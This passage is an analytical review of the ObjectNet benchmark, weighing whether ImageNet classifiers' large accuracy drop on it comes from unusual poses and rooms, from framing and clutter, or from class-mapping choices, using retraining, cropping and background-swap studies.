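The reviewers' broadest objection was that the biases ObjectNet removes are often useful. Kettles are usually in kitchens, and a system that knows this will be right more often. Barbu and colleagues accepted this, but replied that robots and self-driving cars also need to work in unusual situations, which their makers are least likely to have prepared for. Both points seem right, but they affect how to interpret a score. According to the README, the aim is accuracy figures that predict what users will see in the real world. But a random draw makes a chair upside down in a bathroom as common as a chair upright in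 a living room, which is not true of real homes. A low score on ObjectNet therefore suggests that a classifier may fail in rare situations, but probably overstates how often it would fail in an ordinary house.

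## The view that classifiers fail on unfamiliar poses, viewpoints and backgrounds

There are three main explanations for the drop of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues think that classifiers cannot cope with unfamiliar poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. Others attribute much of the drop to framing and labels, since an ObjectNet photograph may show a small object among many others, or one whose class name means something slightly different in ImageNet. Still others see an ordinary distribution shift, on which scores rise with general accuracy and the amount of training data. All three could be partly right, so it matters how much of the drop each explains.

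Barbu and colleagues stated this view most strongly in their reply to reviewers, which NeurIPS published. They wrote that classifiers fail to generalise "not because of a generic problem with performance but because of specific phenomena", namely a lack of invariance to background, viewpoint and rotation. They also argue that ObjectNet is easy in other respects, because objects sit near the centre of the picture, other things rarely hide them, and many of the backgrounds are fairly uncluttered. People do well on it too, scoring about 95% in a preliminary check that a later section examines. If the pictures are otherwise easy and people can recognise the objects, the random poses and rooms look like the obvious cause of the classifiers' failures.

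But that premise is the team's impression of the photographs, and they did not measure clutter or object size. The argument therefore depends mostly on three experiments.

### Six classifiers on the 113 shared classes

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks that were among the best of their year: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). All six had been trained on ImageNet and not on ObjectNet. On the overlap classes, each network scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *Understanding object recognition performance at scale in machines and humans* (Mayo, 2019), a master's thesis by one of the paper's two lead authors, reports a similar fall, from 71% to 25%. In a question-and-answer post, the team said they had expected models to do worse than people, but not by so much.

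Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap between the two scores stayed about the same. In their reply to the reviewers, Barbu and colleagues gave the rule of thumb that each point gained on ImageNet comes with a point gained on ObjectNet. They concluded that the field was making steady general progress without reducing this specific weakness, and that designers would need to change the networks' architecture to deal with rotation, viewpoint and background directly.

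The constant gap is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because any fixed difference in difficulty between two test sets could produce it, whatever the cause. Scores on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set also rose nearly in step with scores on the original, and most of the drop from the old set to the new came from the new pictures being harder for reasons unrelated to pose. The six networks were also all trained on the same pictures, so we can't tell from their results how more or different training data would affect performance.

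The gap has narrowed since 2019. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) lists a large vision transformer at 85.8% on ImageNet and 52.8% on ObjectNet, a gap of 33 points. This network, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, was first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes. A later section discusses whether ordinary progress would predict such gains.

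### Accuracy by room, viewpoint and rotation

To link the drop in accuracy to the controls, Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy by room, viewpoint and rotation. They report a gap between the best and worst settings of 15 points for room, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation, though their chart's caption gives a wider range of 10 to 20. If these properties did not affect the classifier, they argue, accuracy would be about the same in every setting.

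It would not be, because they ranked the settings within each class before averaging over the classes, and luck alone then produces a gap.

Suppose that a classifier has a 29% chance of recognising any kettle or pillow, whatever the room. By luck, it might get 15 of 40 kettles right in kitchens and 8 of 40 in bathrooms, but 8 of 40 pillows right in kitchens and 15 of 40 in bathrooms. Averaged by room, kitchens and bathrooms come out equal. Averaging each object's best room, and then each object's worst, gives 15 of 40 and 8 of 40, a gap of 17.5 points that comes entirely from luck.

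At ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%, a class's score in one room, based on 40 photographs, has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. If the class's true accuracy were the same in all four rooms and its scores were normally distributed around that value, the highest score would still exceed the lowest by an average of 2.06 standard errors, or 14.8 points. For the three viewpoints, with about 53 photographs each, the standard error is 6.2 points and the expected gap is 1.69 standard errors, or 10.5 points.

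These figures are somewhat too high because they are calculated as if every class had 29% accuracy. Barbu and colleagues found 60 to 80% accuracy for plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. Chance produces smaller gaps in classes with very low accuracy. If class accuracies were spread evenly from zero to 58%, which averages 29%, the expected gaps would fall to about 13.2 points for rooms and 9.4 for viewpoints. Classes also differ in size, which raises the figures by only about 3%.

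A real effect does not simply add to the gap from luck. If real differences between settings also follow roughly a normal distribution, the variances add, and the real gap is about

$$\sqrt{R^2 - R_0^2},$$

where $R$ is the reported gap and $R_0$ is the gap expected from luck. The table applies this to both estimates of $R_0$.

| Points of top-1 accuracy | Room | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gap between best and worst | 15 | 15 |
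| Gap from luck, all classes at 29% | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Gap from luck, classes spread from 0 to 58% | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| Real gap that would explain the rest | 3 to 7 | 11 to 12 |

The reported room gap is close to what a classifier that ignored the room would produce. The reported 15 points is rounded, and a true value of 14.5 would be compatible with no room effect. The evidence for a viewpoint effect is stronger, with a real gap of perhaps 11 points, but if the gap were nearer 10 points, the bottom of the caption's range, luck could explain it too.

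The 20-point figure for rotation is harder to interpret. With only about three photographs per rotation in each class and 29% accuracy, the luckiest of the 50 rotations would usually score 100% and the unluckiest zero, so ranking them all should give a gap several times larger than 20 points. Barbu and colleagues must have grouped or trimmed the rotations in some way they do not describe. They say that some classes lack some rotations because the team removed bad photographs, which leaves few pictures in the lower ranks. Nobody can work out how much of the 20 points is luck without knowing the groups, but five or six equal groups would give about that much by luck alone.

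None of the three reviews that NeurIPS published raises this problem, and neither does the meta-review, which accepted the paper's interpretation. The NeurIPS page for the paper by Barbu and colleagues lists no correction. Fixing the problem would not require new photographs. Researchers could rank the rooms for each class on half of the photographs and measure the gap on the other half, where a room that had done well only by chance would lose its advantage. They could also shuffle the room labels at random many times, repeating the ranking each time, to see how often a gap of 15 points appears.

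Pose may still matter, but the 2019 breakdown can't show how large its effects are in real photographs. Computer graphics provide more direct evidence because researchers can turn an object and change nothing else. With rendered objects, *3DB* (2021) found that accuracy varied widely with orientation for uneven shapes such as drills, and less for balls.

### The claim that favourable conditions restore accuracy

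Barbu and colleagues also report that when they chose only the better-performing settings for the three controls, accuracy was "mostly restored" to the level seen on ImageNet and other datasets. This is the paper's most important claim, because if undoing the controls removes the drop, other explanations can account for little of it. One reviewer called the claim crucial and took it to rule out other causes, such as lighting. But the paper gives no figure for the restored accuracy or for the number of photographs used to measure it.

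The reported gaps for room, viewpoint and rotation seem too small to explain the whole drop of 40 to 45 points. They add up to 50 points, but each runs from the worst setting to the best, and ResNet-152's average accuracy of 29% lies somewhere between the two. Moving from the average to the best setting gains only about half of each gap, or 7 to 8 points each for room and viewpoint and 10 for rotation. That raises accuracy from 29% to about 54%. ResNet-152 scores 69 to 74% on ImageNet's pictures of these classes, so 15 to 20 points of the drop remain. If the effects multiply instead of adding, so that a good room helps more in a good pose, accuracy reaches about 62%, which is still below its ImageNet accuracy. Both estimates also use the reported gaps as they stand, including any part that is due to chance.

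How the team picked the favourable photographs matters even more, and their two descriptions of this differ. The paper refers to the better-performing settings, which suggests that they selected by score. If they chose settings separately for each class and scored them on the same photographs, the result would prove very little. The 160 photographs of a typical class fall into about 140 of the 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation, so most of the combinations that occur have a single photograph and a score of either zero or 100%. Keeping the best-scoring combinations would then mean keeping the photographs that the classifier got right, which would restore accuracy on any dataset, even if the errors were random.

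In the reply to the reviewers, the team instead describes a subset of photographs with "the same biases as those in ImageNet", on which classifiers did as well as people. This would be a fair test if the team chose the photographs for their resemblance to ImageNet, without looking at the scores, for example by keeping upright chairs in living rooms because web photographs show chairs that way. If accuracy largely recovered on such a subset, that would be strong evidence that unfamiliar conditions cause the drop, though it would not separate the effect of pose from that of whatever comes with it, such as the hands that hold tilted objects. But the reply gives no numbers either, and no rule for choosing the photographs.

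A factor that affects nearly all ObjectNet photographs, such as phone cameras, small objects or the wording of the class names, would lower accuracy by about the same amount in every room and pose. Comparing results by room or rotation would therefore not reveal it, however large its effect. At least one such factor seems to matter a great deal, since *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that cropping the pictures to the labelled objects raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points without changing any object's pose.

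### Retraining the last layer on ObjectNet

The third experiment tested whether a classifier can adapt to ObjectNet through fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on new pictures. The dataset's licence otherwise forbids this. Barbu and colleagues reasoned that if ObjectNet were hard only because its photographs shared a distinctive look, the network would learn that look from a few examples per class, as usually happens with other datasets.

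They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152. The earlier layers turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class $j$:

$$z_j = w_j \cdot h(x) + b_j.$$

Retraining the last layer changes only the weights $w_j$ and $b_j$, so the network can learn to use its existing features differently but cannot learn new ones. The team retrained the layer once with the overlap classes and once with all 313 classes, and measured top-1 accuracy.

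| Photographs per class used for retraining | 113 overlap classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues compare this with results from a survey by Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. They calculate that eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 of the survey's datasets, against 10 points on ObjectNet. They told the reviewers that each doubling of the ObjectNet photographs added only about 2 points. At that rate, a network at 50% accuracy would need ten more doublings to gain another 20 points, or about 65,000 photographs per class, compared with about 1,300 in ImageNet. This is their main reason for saying that more data alone won't solve the problem.

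Accuracy rose by 2 points per doubling only in the later part of the curve. Going from 8 to 16 photographs added 6 points on the overlap classes and 5 on all classes. The increase from 29% to 50% recovers about half of the original drop, which seems a lot for a test that is supposed to show resistance to retraining. Some of the increase may be artificial, because a last layer retrained on 113 classes has only 113 possible answers, while the original has 1,000. Barbu and colleagues do not say whether the 29% baseline allowed all 1,000.

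The comparison with other datasets is also uneven. The 37 points seem to be the gain from one image per class to eight, because Barbu and colleagues explain the smaller gains on two of the datasets by saying that accuracy was already over 60% with a single image. A network that has seen one picture of each flower species still has nearly everything to learn. ResNet-152 had already trained on around 1,300 pictures of each overlap class when it scored 29%, so it had much less to gain from eight more. The gain from one photograph per class to eight on all 313 ObjectNet classes would be a closer comparison. According to the reply, the team ran the experiment with one photograph per class but did not publish the score.

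The pictures differ too. Kornblith and colleagues used datasets of flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, food and textures, among others, and each dataset's training and test pictures come from the same collection. Eight pictures of a flower probably look a lot like the other pictures of that flower. Eight ObjectNet photographs of a teapot are likely to show eight different teapots in several rooms and at most eight of the 50 rotations, so it is not surprising that a network learns less from them. This fits the view that random poses and rooms make ObjectNet hard, but differences between homes, cameras and the teapots themselves would slow learning in the same way.

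### What slow learning says about the cause

Training only the last layer also limits how much a network can learn. Kornblith and colleagues found that retraining the whole network beat training a new last layer in 179 of 192 pairings of a network and a dataset, and the difference was generally larger on bigger datasets. With very few pictures, training only the last layer did as well or better. Barbu and colleagues' choice was therefore reasonable for 8 photographs per class, but it may have limited the network at 64.

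Training on ObjectNet is banned, but Hwang and colleagues did it anyway in a study of what networks forget during fine-tuning. They started with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which scored 33.0% on the overlap classes. Retraining the last layer on all the photographs of those classes raised the score on those same photographs to 57.8%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 97.7%. A large network can memorise pictures, so the 97.7% does not show that it would recognise new ones. Retraining only the last layer gave just 57.8% in the training time they allowed, even on photographs it had trained on, so a score of 50% on new photographs may be close to the most that the existing features permit.

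That would support Barbu and colleagues if ObjectNet were the only test set to behave this way, but the same table has similar results for test sets without controls for pose. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, rose from 28.0% to 58.8% when the last layer was trained on it. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, rose from 15.0% to 42.4%. The sets differ in their numbers of classes and pictures, so small differences between these figures mean little. Still, a last layer does poorly on many kinds of unfamiliar picture, so its poor results on ObjectNet do not point to pose in particular.

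Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that had learned to rely on misleading cues. One of their tests used pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, and it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining that layer on a small set of pictures in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated fixed much of the problem.

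ObjectNet's photographs are such a set, because the team assigned the rooms at random. If ResNet-152 failed mainly because it relied on familiar rooms, such as kitchens for kettles, retraining its last layer on these photographs should have recovered most of the lost accuracy. It recovered at most half. The comparison is loose, since telling two kinds of bird apart is much easier than choosing among 113 classes, and 64 photographs per class may be too few to reweight so many features reliably. But together with the small or absent room effect in the breakdown, it suggests that reliance on familiar rooms causes less of the drop than Barbu and colleagues thought. The rest would have to come from features that the network lacks or that something else in the picture overrides. These could include features for an object's unfamiliar side or for an object that takes up a small part of a cluttered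 frame.

To tie the slow learning to the controls, the team would have needed a second set of photographs, taken by the same workers with the same phones, with objects left where and how people normally keep them. If retraining helped much more on that set than on ObjectNet, the random poses and rooms would be the likely reason. The second set would also have shown how much of the original 40-to-45-point drop comes from the controls and how much from photographing household objects at home with a phone. Every ObjectNet photograph had an assigned room, viewpoint and rotation, so the only available comparison is with ImageNet, which differs in those other respects too.

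## The view that much of the drop comes from framing and clutter

ImageNet and ObjectNet also differ in how their photographs frame objects. An ImageNet picture usually shows one object from close up, while an ObjectNet photograph often shows the labelled object with several others around it. Ali Borji, a computer-vision researcher, raised this difference as an objection in *ObjectNet Dataset* and developed the point a year later in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021). In the later paper, Borji argues that a score on the whole photograph depends on both finding the object and recognising it, which researchers usually treat as separate tasks with their own models and tests.

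If a photograph labelled "mug" also shows a keyboard and a lamp, a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. Top-5 scoring helps only partly, because all five guesses can be other objects in the picture.

Neither Barbu and colleagues nor Borji counted the objects in ObjectNet's photographs. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues did so in *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), using a detector, a program that looks for objects and draws boxes around them. On the classes that the two datasets share, ObjectNet's photographs contained more objects on average, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.02 and 0.04 at two detector settings). A comparison of thousands of pictures usually picks up even small differences, so this one is probably small, although the detector may have missed some oddly posed objects. If framing matters, the size of the labelled object is a likelier reason than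 the number of things around it.

### What happened when Borji drew boxes

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes. Where several objects of the same class stood together, such as chairs round a table, the box included all of them. Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, then classified the cropped boxes instead of the whole scenes.

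Given only Borji's boxes around the objects, the networks scored 10 to 15 percentage points above the figures Barbu and colleagues had published for them. When Borji ran both the whole photographs and the boxes through the same code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, with or without boxes. Borji noticed that these photographs typically show a single pin in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera, so they are framed much like web pictures. The revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of very large networks by Google researchers, also reports a clear improvement with Borji's boxes.

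Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop of 40 to 45 still leaves a large gap of 25 to 35 points. Borji calculates that even if the boxes added 30 points to the best published results, ObjectNet accuracy would be at least 15 points below ImageNet accuracy. Borji therefore agrees with Barbu and colleagues that ObjectNet is hard, and attributes some of the remaining difficulty to problems a box cannot fix, such as fans in motion, hammers in shadow, hands covering the object, and a pet food container that only its lettering identifies.

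A later test by Borji counts against framing as the whole explanation. If classifiers fail mainly because they cannot find the object, detectors should do much better. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji took two detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many objects, and ran them on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes that COCO also has. Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which rewards boxes that fit the object and carry the right name. One detector's score fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet, and the other's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. The ObjectNet scores are somewhat too low because Borji marked only one object in each photograph, so a detector that correctly found a second chair would have lost points. But that seems unlikely to account for a loss of more than half.

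### What a network receives from a phone photograph

Phone photographs are often tall and narrow, and Taesiri and colleagues report that ObjectNet's have proportions of 2:3 or 9:16. The standard preparation shrinks a 9:16 photograph to 256 by 455 pixels before the centre crop. The share of the photograph that survives is

$$\frac{224 \times 224}{256 \times 455} \approx 0.43.$$

The crop removes 16 pixels from each side and about 115 each from the top and bottom, so the network doesn't receive the top or bottom quarter of the scene. The crop keeps 51% of the area of a 2:3 photograph.

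A square object that spans a quarter of an ObjectNet photograph's width reaches the network 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the input. Fatima and colleagues found that ImageNet's objects fill about half the picture on average, which for a square object would be about 158 pixels across. The ObjectNet object therefore appears about 40% as wide as the typical object in the training pictures.

The table compares the centre crop with two other ways of preparing the same photograph.

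| Preparation | Share of the photograph kept | Object as the network receives it | Share of the input it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | 43% | 64 × 64 pixels | 8% |
| Squashing the whole photograph into a square | 100% | 56 × 32 pixels | 3.5% |
| Box crop | 3.5% | 224 × 224 pixels | 100% |

The box crop makes the object 3.5 times as wide as the centre crop does, and it preserves more detail. In a photograph 1,080 pixels wide, this object spans 270 pixels, so the software shrinks it only slightly to fit the box crop into 224 pixels. The centre crop loses most of that detail. Squashing the photograph keeps everything in view but turns a round plate into an oval nearly twice as wide as it is high.

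### Why the same boxes gave two different gains

The 10-to-15-point gain and the 20-to-30-point gain use the same box scores but different starting points. If ResNet-152 scored about 42% on the boxes, that would be 13 points above the 29% that Barbu and colleagues reported. A gain of 25 points in Borji's own code would then mean that ResNet-152 scored only about 17% on whole photographs there, so something in Borji's preparation or scoring must have lowered the score by around 12 points.

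Borji suggests that Barbu and colleagues may have used test-time augmentation, showing the network several altered copies of a test picture and combining its answers. This probably isn't a sufficient explanation. Taesiri and colleagues tried a common version on ObjectNet, using ten crops of each picture (the centre, the four corners and their mirror images). Averaging the answers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.2% to 29.9%, and taking the most confident answer lowered it to 33.9%. A more elaborate method, which briefly adjusts the network to each test picture, raised accuracy by about 3 points.

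The way Borji resized the photographs is a better candidate. In a related test on ObjectNet pictures with added noise and blur, Borji resized both the full images and the boxes to 224 by 224 pixels. If this squashed tall photographs, and if the main test used the same step, both smaller objects and distorted shapes would lower the whole-photograph scores. Box crops of long thin objects such as brooms would also be distorted, though, so the box scores may be too low as well.

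The number of classes that each team allowed as answers could also affect accuracy. On whole photographs, Taesiri and colleagues got 36.2% from a ResNet-50, while Barbu and colleagues got 29% from the deeper ResNet-152. This gap is nearly as large as the gain the boxes are supposed to give.

The larger gain is the fairer comparison in that both sides use the same code, but if the whole photographs were squashed, it overstates what cropping to the box adds to the standard preparation. Borji expects that running the boxes through the original code would raise the scores further. That would be true if the original code was better in general, but less so if its advantage came from a centre crop, which already enlarges the object a little and so provides part of the same benefit as the box.

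### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues tried to find the upper limit of what reframing could achieve. They resized each picture so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels, and cut out a 224-pixel square around each of nine points on a grid. This gave 324 versions of every picture, some zoomed far out and others far in. They counted a picture as correctly classified if the network named the object in at least one version.

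When a picture counts as correct if the model names the object in at least one crop, ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet rises from 36.2% to 76.8%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, rises from 14.2% to 59.7%. Pose alone can't make the objects in those correctly named pictures unrecognisable to the model, because zooming doesn't change an object's pose.

But a best-of-324 score is a very generous ceiling. Whoever picks the best crop has to know the right answer already. There are also more attempts than overlap classes, so a program that guessed a different class each time would be certain to hit the right one, which is why Taesiri and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 100%. Guesses that could repeat would still reach about 94%:

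$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{113}\right)^{324} \approx 0.94.$$

Unlike a random guesser, a trained network mostly gives the same answer to similar crops, so it can score lower than one. But some crops show only a corner of the scene, and if the network answers "broom" when shown a patch of floor, that counts as a success if the label happens to be "broom".

With the 36 most useful crops, guessing reaches only 31.9% while ResNet-50 reaches 69.6%, so luck doesn't explain most of the improvement. But Taesiri and colleagues chose those crops by how many test pictures could be classified correctly with them, which also favours a high score.

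The gain from zooming in mostly disappears when nobody tells the network which crop to use. Averaging ResNet-50's answers over the zoomed-in crops gave 34.2%, 2 points below the single centre crop, although averaging added 3 points for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Borji's test falls between picking the best crop and averaging them all, because a person who knows the label draws the box but the network gets only one attempt.

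Using the best of 324 crops also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet. Its gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet shrank from about 40 points to 20, but did not close even with help that no real system would have. The remaining gap may understate the difference, because ImageNet accuracy had little room left to rise and because 324 attempts help more when there are fewer classes.

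Taesiri and colleagues also found a strong centre bias in ObjectNet. When they restricted the network to crops around one grid position at a time, accuracy on ObjectNet was about 23 percentage points lower at the worst off-centre position than at the centre, compared with 1 to 5 points on datasets such as ImageNet. They attribute this to the tall photographs, in which crops near the top or bottom tend to miss the object. The on-screen outline in the app used to collect the photographs probably contributed.

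This supports the claim by Barbu and colleagues that the objects sit near the middle. It also means that the standard crop seldom removes the object entirely, so the object's small size probably hurts accuracy more than cropping does. Zooming in on the centre raised the ObjectNet accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks that Taesiri and colleagues tested. They worry that a new model could improve its ObjectNet score by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual poses.

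Zooming to the centre did not help CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, which learned from captioned web pictures and classifies an image by comparing it with class names. It scored 66.3% with the standard crop and lost accuracy whenever Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in or out. One of their explanations is that CLIP already concentrates on the relevant part of the picture, and another is that it needs some background. Another of their tests supports the first explanation. When they blacked out everything outside the object boxes in ImageNet pictures, without enlarging the objects, ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 68.0%, but CLIP only from 75.0% to 74.5%. CLIP seems to rely little on background, at least on ImageNet. Zooming in may lower its accuracy simply because it cuts off parts of larger objects.

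### Why tight crops lower accuracy on ImageNet

Cropping to the object lowers accuracy on ImageNet, so it doesn't always make recognition easier. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) drew new boxes around the objects that people notice at once in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When they cropped each image tightly to its largest box, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model they tested. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, fell from 88.3% to 79.6%.

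Volkov and colleagues also tested the models on separate crops of all 96,051 boxes, which covered a third of the picture on average. EfficientNetV2's accuracy fell to 63.7%. EVA-02, the most accurate model in the comparison, fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. On a full picture with several objects, naming any of them counts as correct, but on a crop the answer has to match the box's label. Many of the extra boxes also contain minor objects that nobody would have chosen as the photograph's subject.

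Volkov and colleagues then took the 38,628 boxes that overlapped no others and expanded each crop as far as possible without touching another box. The expanded crops covered 82% of the picture on average, and accuracy was mostly 8 to 20 points higher than on the tight crops. The researchers conclude that the surroundings help. That is likely, but the two sets of crops don't contain the same objects, and an object with nothing else near it may be easier to recognise anyway.

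Borji ran a similar test on COCO with the opposite result. He took 1,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, including chairs, books and boats, in which the object's bounding box covered a third of the picture on average. He trained three copies of a small network, ResNet-18, one on the full scenes, one on only the part inside the box, and one on the object alone against a dark background. They scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% respectively on 300 test pictures. The 2-point difference between the box and the object alone is within sampling error, but the 11-point gain from the full scene to the box is probably real.

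The crops in the two studies covered about the same share of the picture, so crop size alone can't explain why the studies disagree. Their models were trained differently. Borji's network was trained on tight crops, while the models that Volkov and colleagues tested were trained mostly on pictures that included an object's surroundings, and had come to rely on those surroundings. Borji's network also had only 700 training pictures, too few to learn which part of a busy scene a label refers to.

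Cropping therefore helps most when the object is small in the frame but sharp in the original photograph, and when the scene contains other nameable objects. ObjectNet's phone photographs often meet both conditions. Cropping helps less, or does harm, when the object already fills much of the picture, because it removes surroundings the network has learned to use and adds little detail. It can also fail for tiny objects. Volkov and colleagues found that some objects only a few dozen pixels across are recognisable only from their context, so cropping and enlarging them removes that context and leaves a blur.

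### Size, position and background

Fatima and colleagues measured the effects of size, position and background separately by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them back. They used a program to fill the hole that each object left. They shrank the object's box to 112, 84 or 56 pixels and placed it in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel image. The background was either the object's own or one from another picture chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on the unaltered pictures.

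| Object size in pixels | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 × 84 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 × 56 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, while shrinking it from 112 to 56 pixels on its own background lowered accuracy by 27. The objects are in whatever poses ImageNet's photographers chose, so none of this loss comes from unusual poses. The object in the phone photograph above would be 64 pixels wide when it reached the network. By interpolation between the rows of the table, a ResNet-50 would recognise about 44% of objects of that size on their own background, 32 points below its normal accuracy.

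That is the best evidence that framing alone could produce a drop of the size seen on ObjectNet. Whether it does depends on how large ObjectNet's objects appear in the frame, which is less clear. Borji reports that almost all the objects in the detector test count as large by COCO's definition, but that only requires covering more than 96 by 96 pixels, about 3% of a typical COCO picture. An object can easily meet that standard and still fill much less of the frame than ImageNet's objects do.

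The pasted pictures also make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, so each object had a visible edge and some of its original background around it, which a network never sees in ordinary photographs. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations in the table, it reached 54.6% on 56-pixel objects in the centre of random backgrounds. Much of the loss therefore comes from a lack of training on such pictures, not from having too few pixels to identify the object.

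Unfamiliar backgrounds reduce accuracy more when objects are small. With a random background, the network keeps 71% of the accuracy it had on the object's own background at 112 pixels, but only 23% at 56 pixels. A small object provides less evidence of what it is, so the rest of the picture has more influence on the answer. If ObjectNet's photographs combine small objects with unexpected rooms, the two problems would make each other worse, and the drop could not be split into a fixed share for each.

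Fatima and colleagues found signs of the same effect in ImageNet's own pictures. They removed the objects, filled the holes, and tested whether a network could identify the missing object from the background. It did better on classes whose objects are usually small or off-centre. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that networks learn to rely more on the background for these classes.

### Separating clutter from an unfamiliar setting

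Cropping images to Borji's boxes removes both clutter, meaning other objects that could be labelled, and the setting, such as a bathroom floor under a kettle, which can mislead a network even when there is nothing else in the picture to name. Barbu and colleagues randomised the setting but not the clutter. A gain from removing misleading settings would therefore support their explanation of the drop, while a gain from removing clutter or enlarging the object would support Borji's.

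In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, cut out the objects, and pasted each one onto the background of another picture, from which they had removed the main object. In one version the background came from a picture of the same class, and in another it came from a class chosen at random. The object, its size and the pasting method were the same in both, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background.

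Five networks trained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 points lower when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds than when they were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class. ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random backgrounds. Cutting and pasting therefore lowered its accuracy by 14 points before the type of background changed. Comparing only the original pictures with the random backgrounds would have overstated the effect of the background as 20 points instead of 6.

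Xiao and colleagues report that 87.5% of the objects could be misclassified with some background. That is a worst case, found by searching for a background that makes the network answer with the background's class, so it exaggerates in the opposite direction from the best of 324 crops. They also estimate that about 35% of the pictures need their background for a correct answer, because the network gets the full picture right but the same object on a random background wrong. The true share is probably lower, since some of those objects will have failed because of the cutting and pasting.

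Networks can use the background to classify a picture when the object is missing. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the objects removed, and the networks named the missing object's class 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds but also less easily misled by them.

These results suggest that the setting could account for perhaps 6 to 14 points of ObjectNet's drop, though the comparison is loose. Seven of the nine classes are animals, which are tied to habitats, while a mug could be in any room of a house. Moving a kettle from a kitchen to a bedroom also changes the scene much less than moving a fish from water to a street. Both differences probably make the effect smaller on ObjectNet. This fits the results of Barbu and colleagues, where the gap between rooms is about 3 to 7 points at most after removing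 differences due to chance. Small objects could make the effect larger, as the pasted pictures show.

The random backgrounds used by Fatima and colleagues don't separate clutter from setting as cleanly. Their program removed only the labelled objects, and they acknowledge that other things remained in the scenery, so a random background could add both a misleading setting and a competing object.

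A plain background removes both, but an object floating on solid black is itself an unusual picture. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) deals with this by pasting cut-out objects onto three backgrounds: black, white, and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as they are in natural photographs. If a network does equally well on all three, the choice of background probably isn't affecting the result.

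Borji's boxes would allow a similar test on ObjectNet itself. Researchers could cover everything outside the box, which would remove the clutter and the room but leave the object at its original small size. They could also enlarge the object together with some of its surroundings, which would correct the size but keep part of the room. Comparing both scores with the score for the tight box would show how much of Borji's gain comes from enlarging the object and how much from removing its surroundings.

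## How class lists and wrong labels affect the score

ObjectNet and ImageNet have different class lists, so researchers need a class mapping, a table that lists which ImageNet labels count as correct for each ObjectNet class. They also have to decide which answers a model may give and how to handle photographs that show several objects. For the same model and photographs, these choices can change the overall score by several points, and the score for a single class by far more.

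### Which answers count as correct

The mapping file in Borji's GitHub repository has 113 entries, one for each overlap class. For 104 classes, only one ImageNet label counts as correct, and for the other nine, two or three do. An alarm clock, for example, can be labelled "analog clock" or "digital clock". In total, 125 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are correct for some ObjectNet class, and the other 875 always count as wrong.

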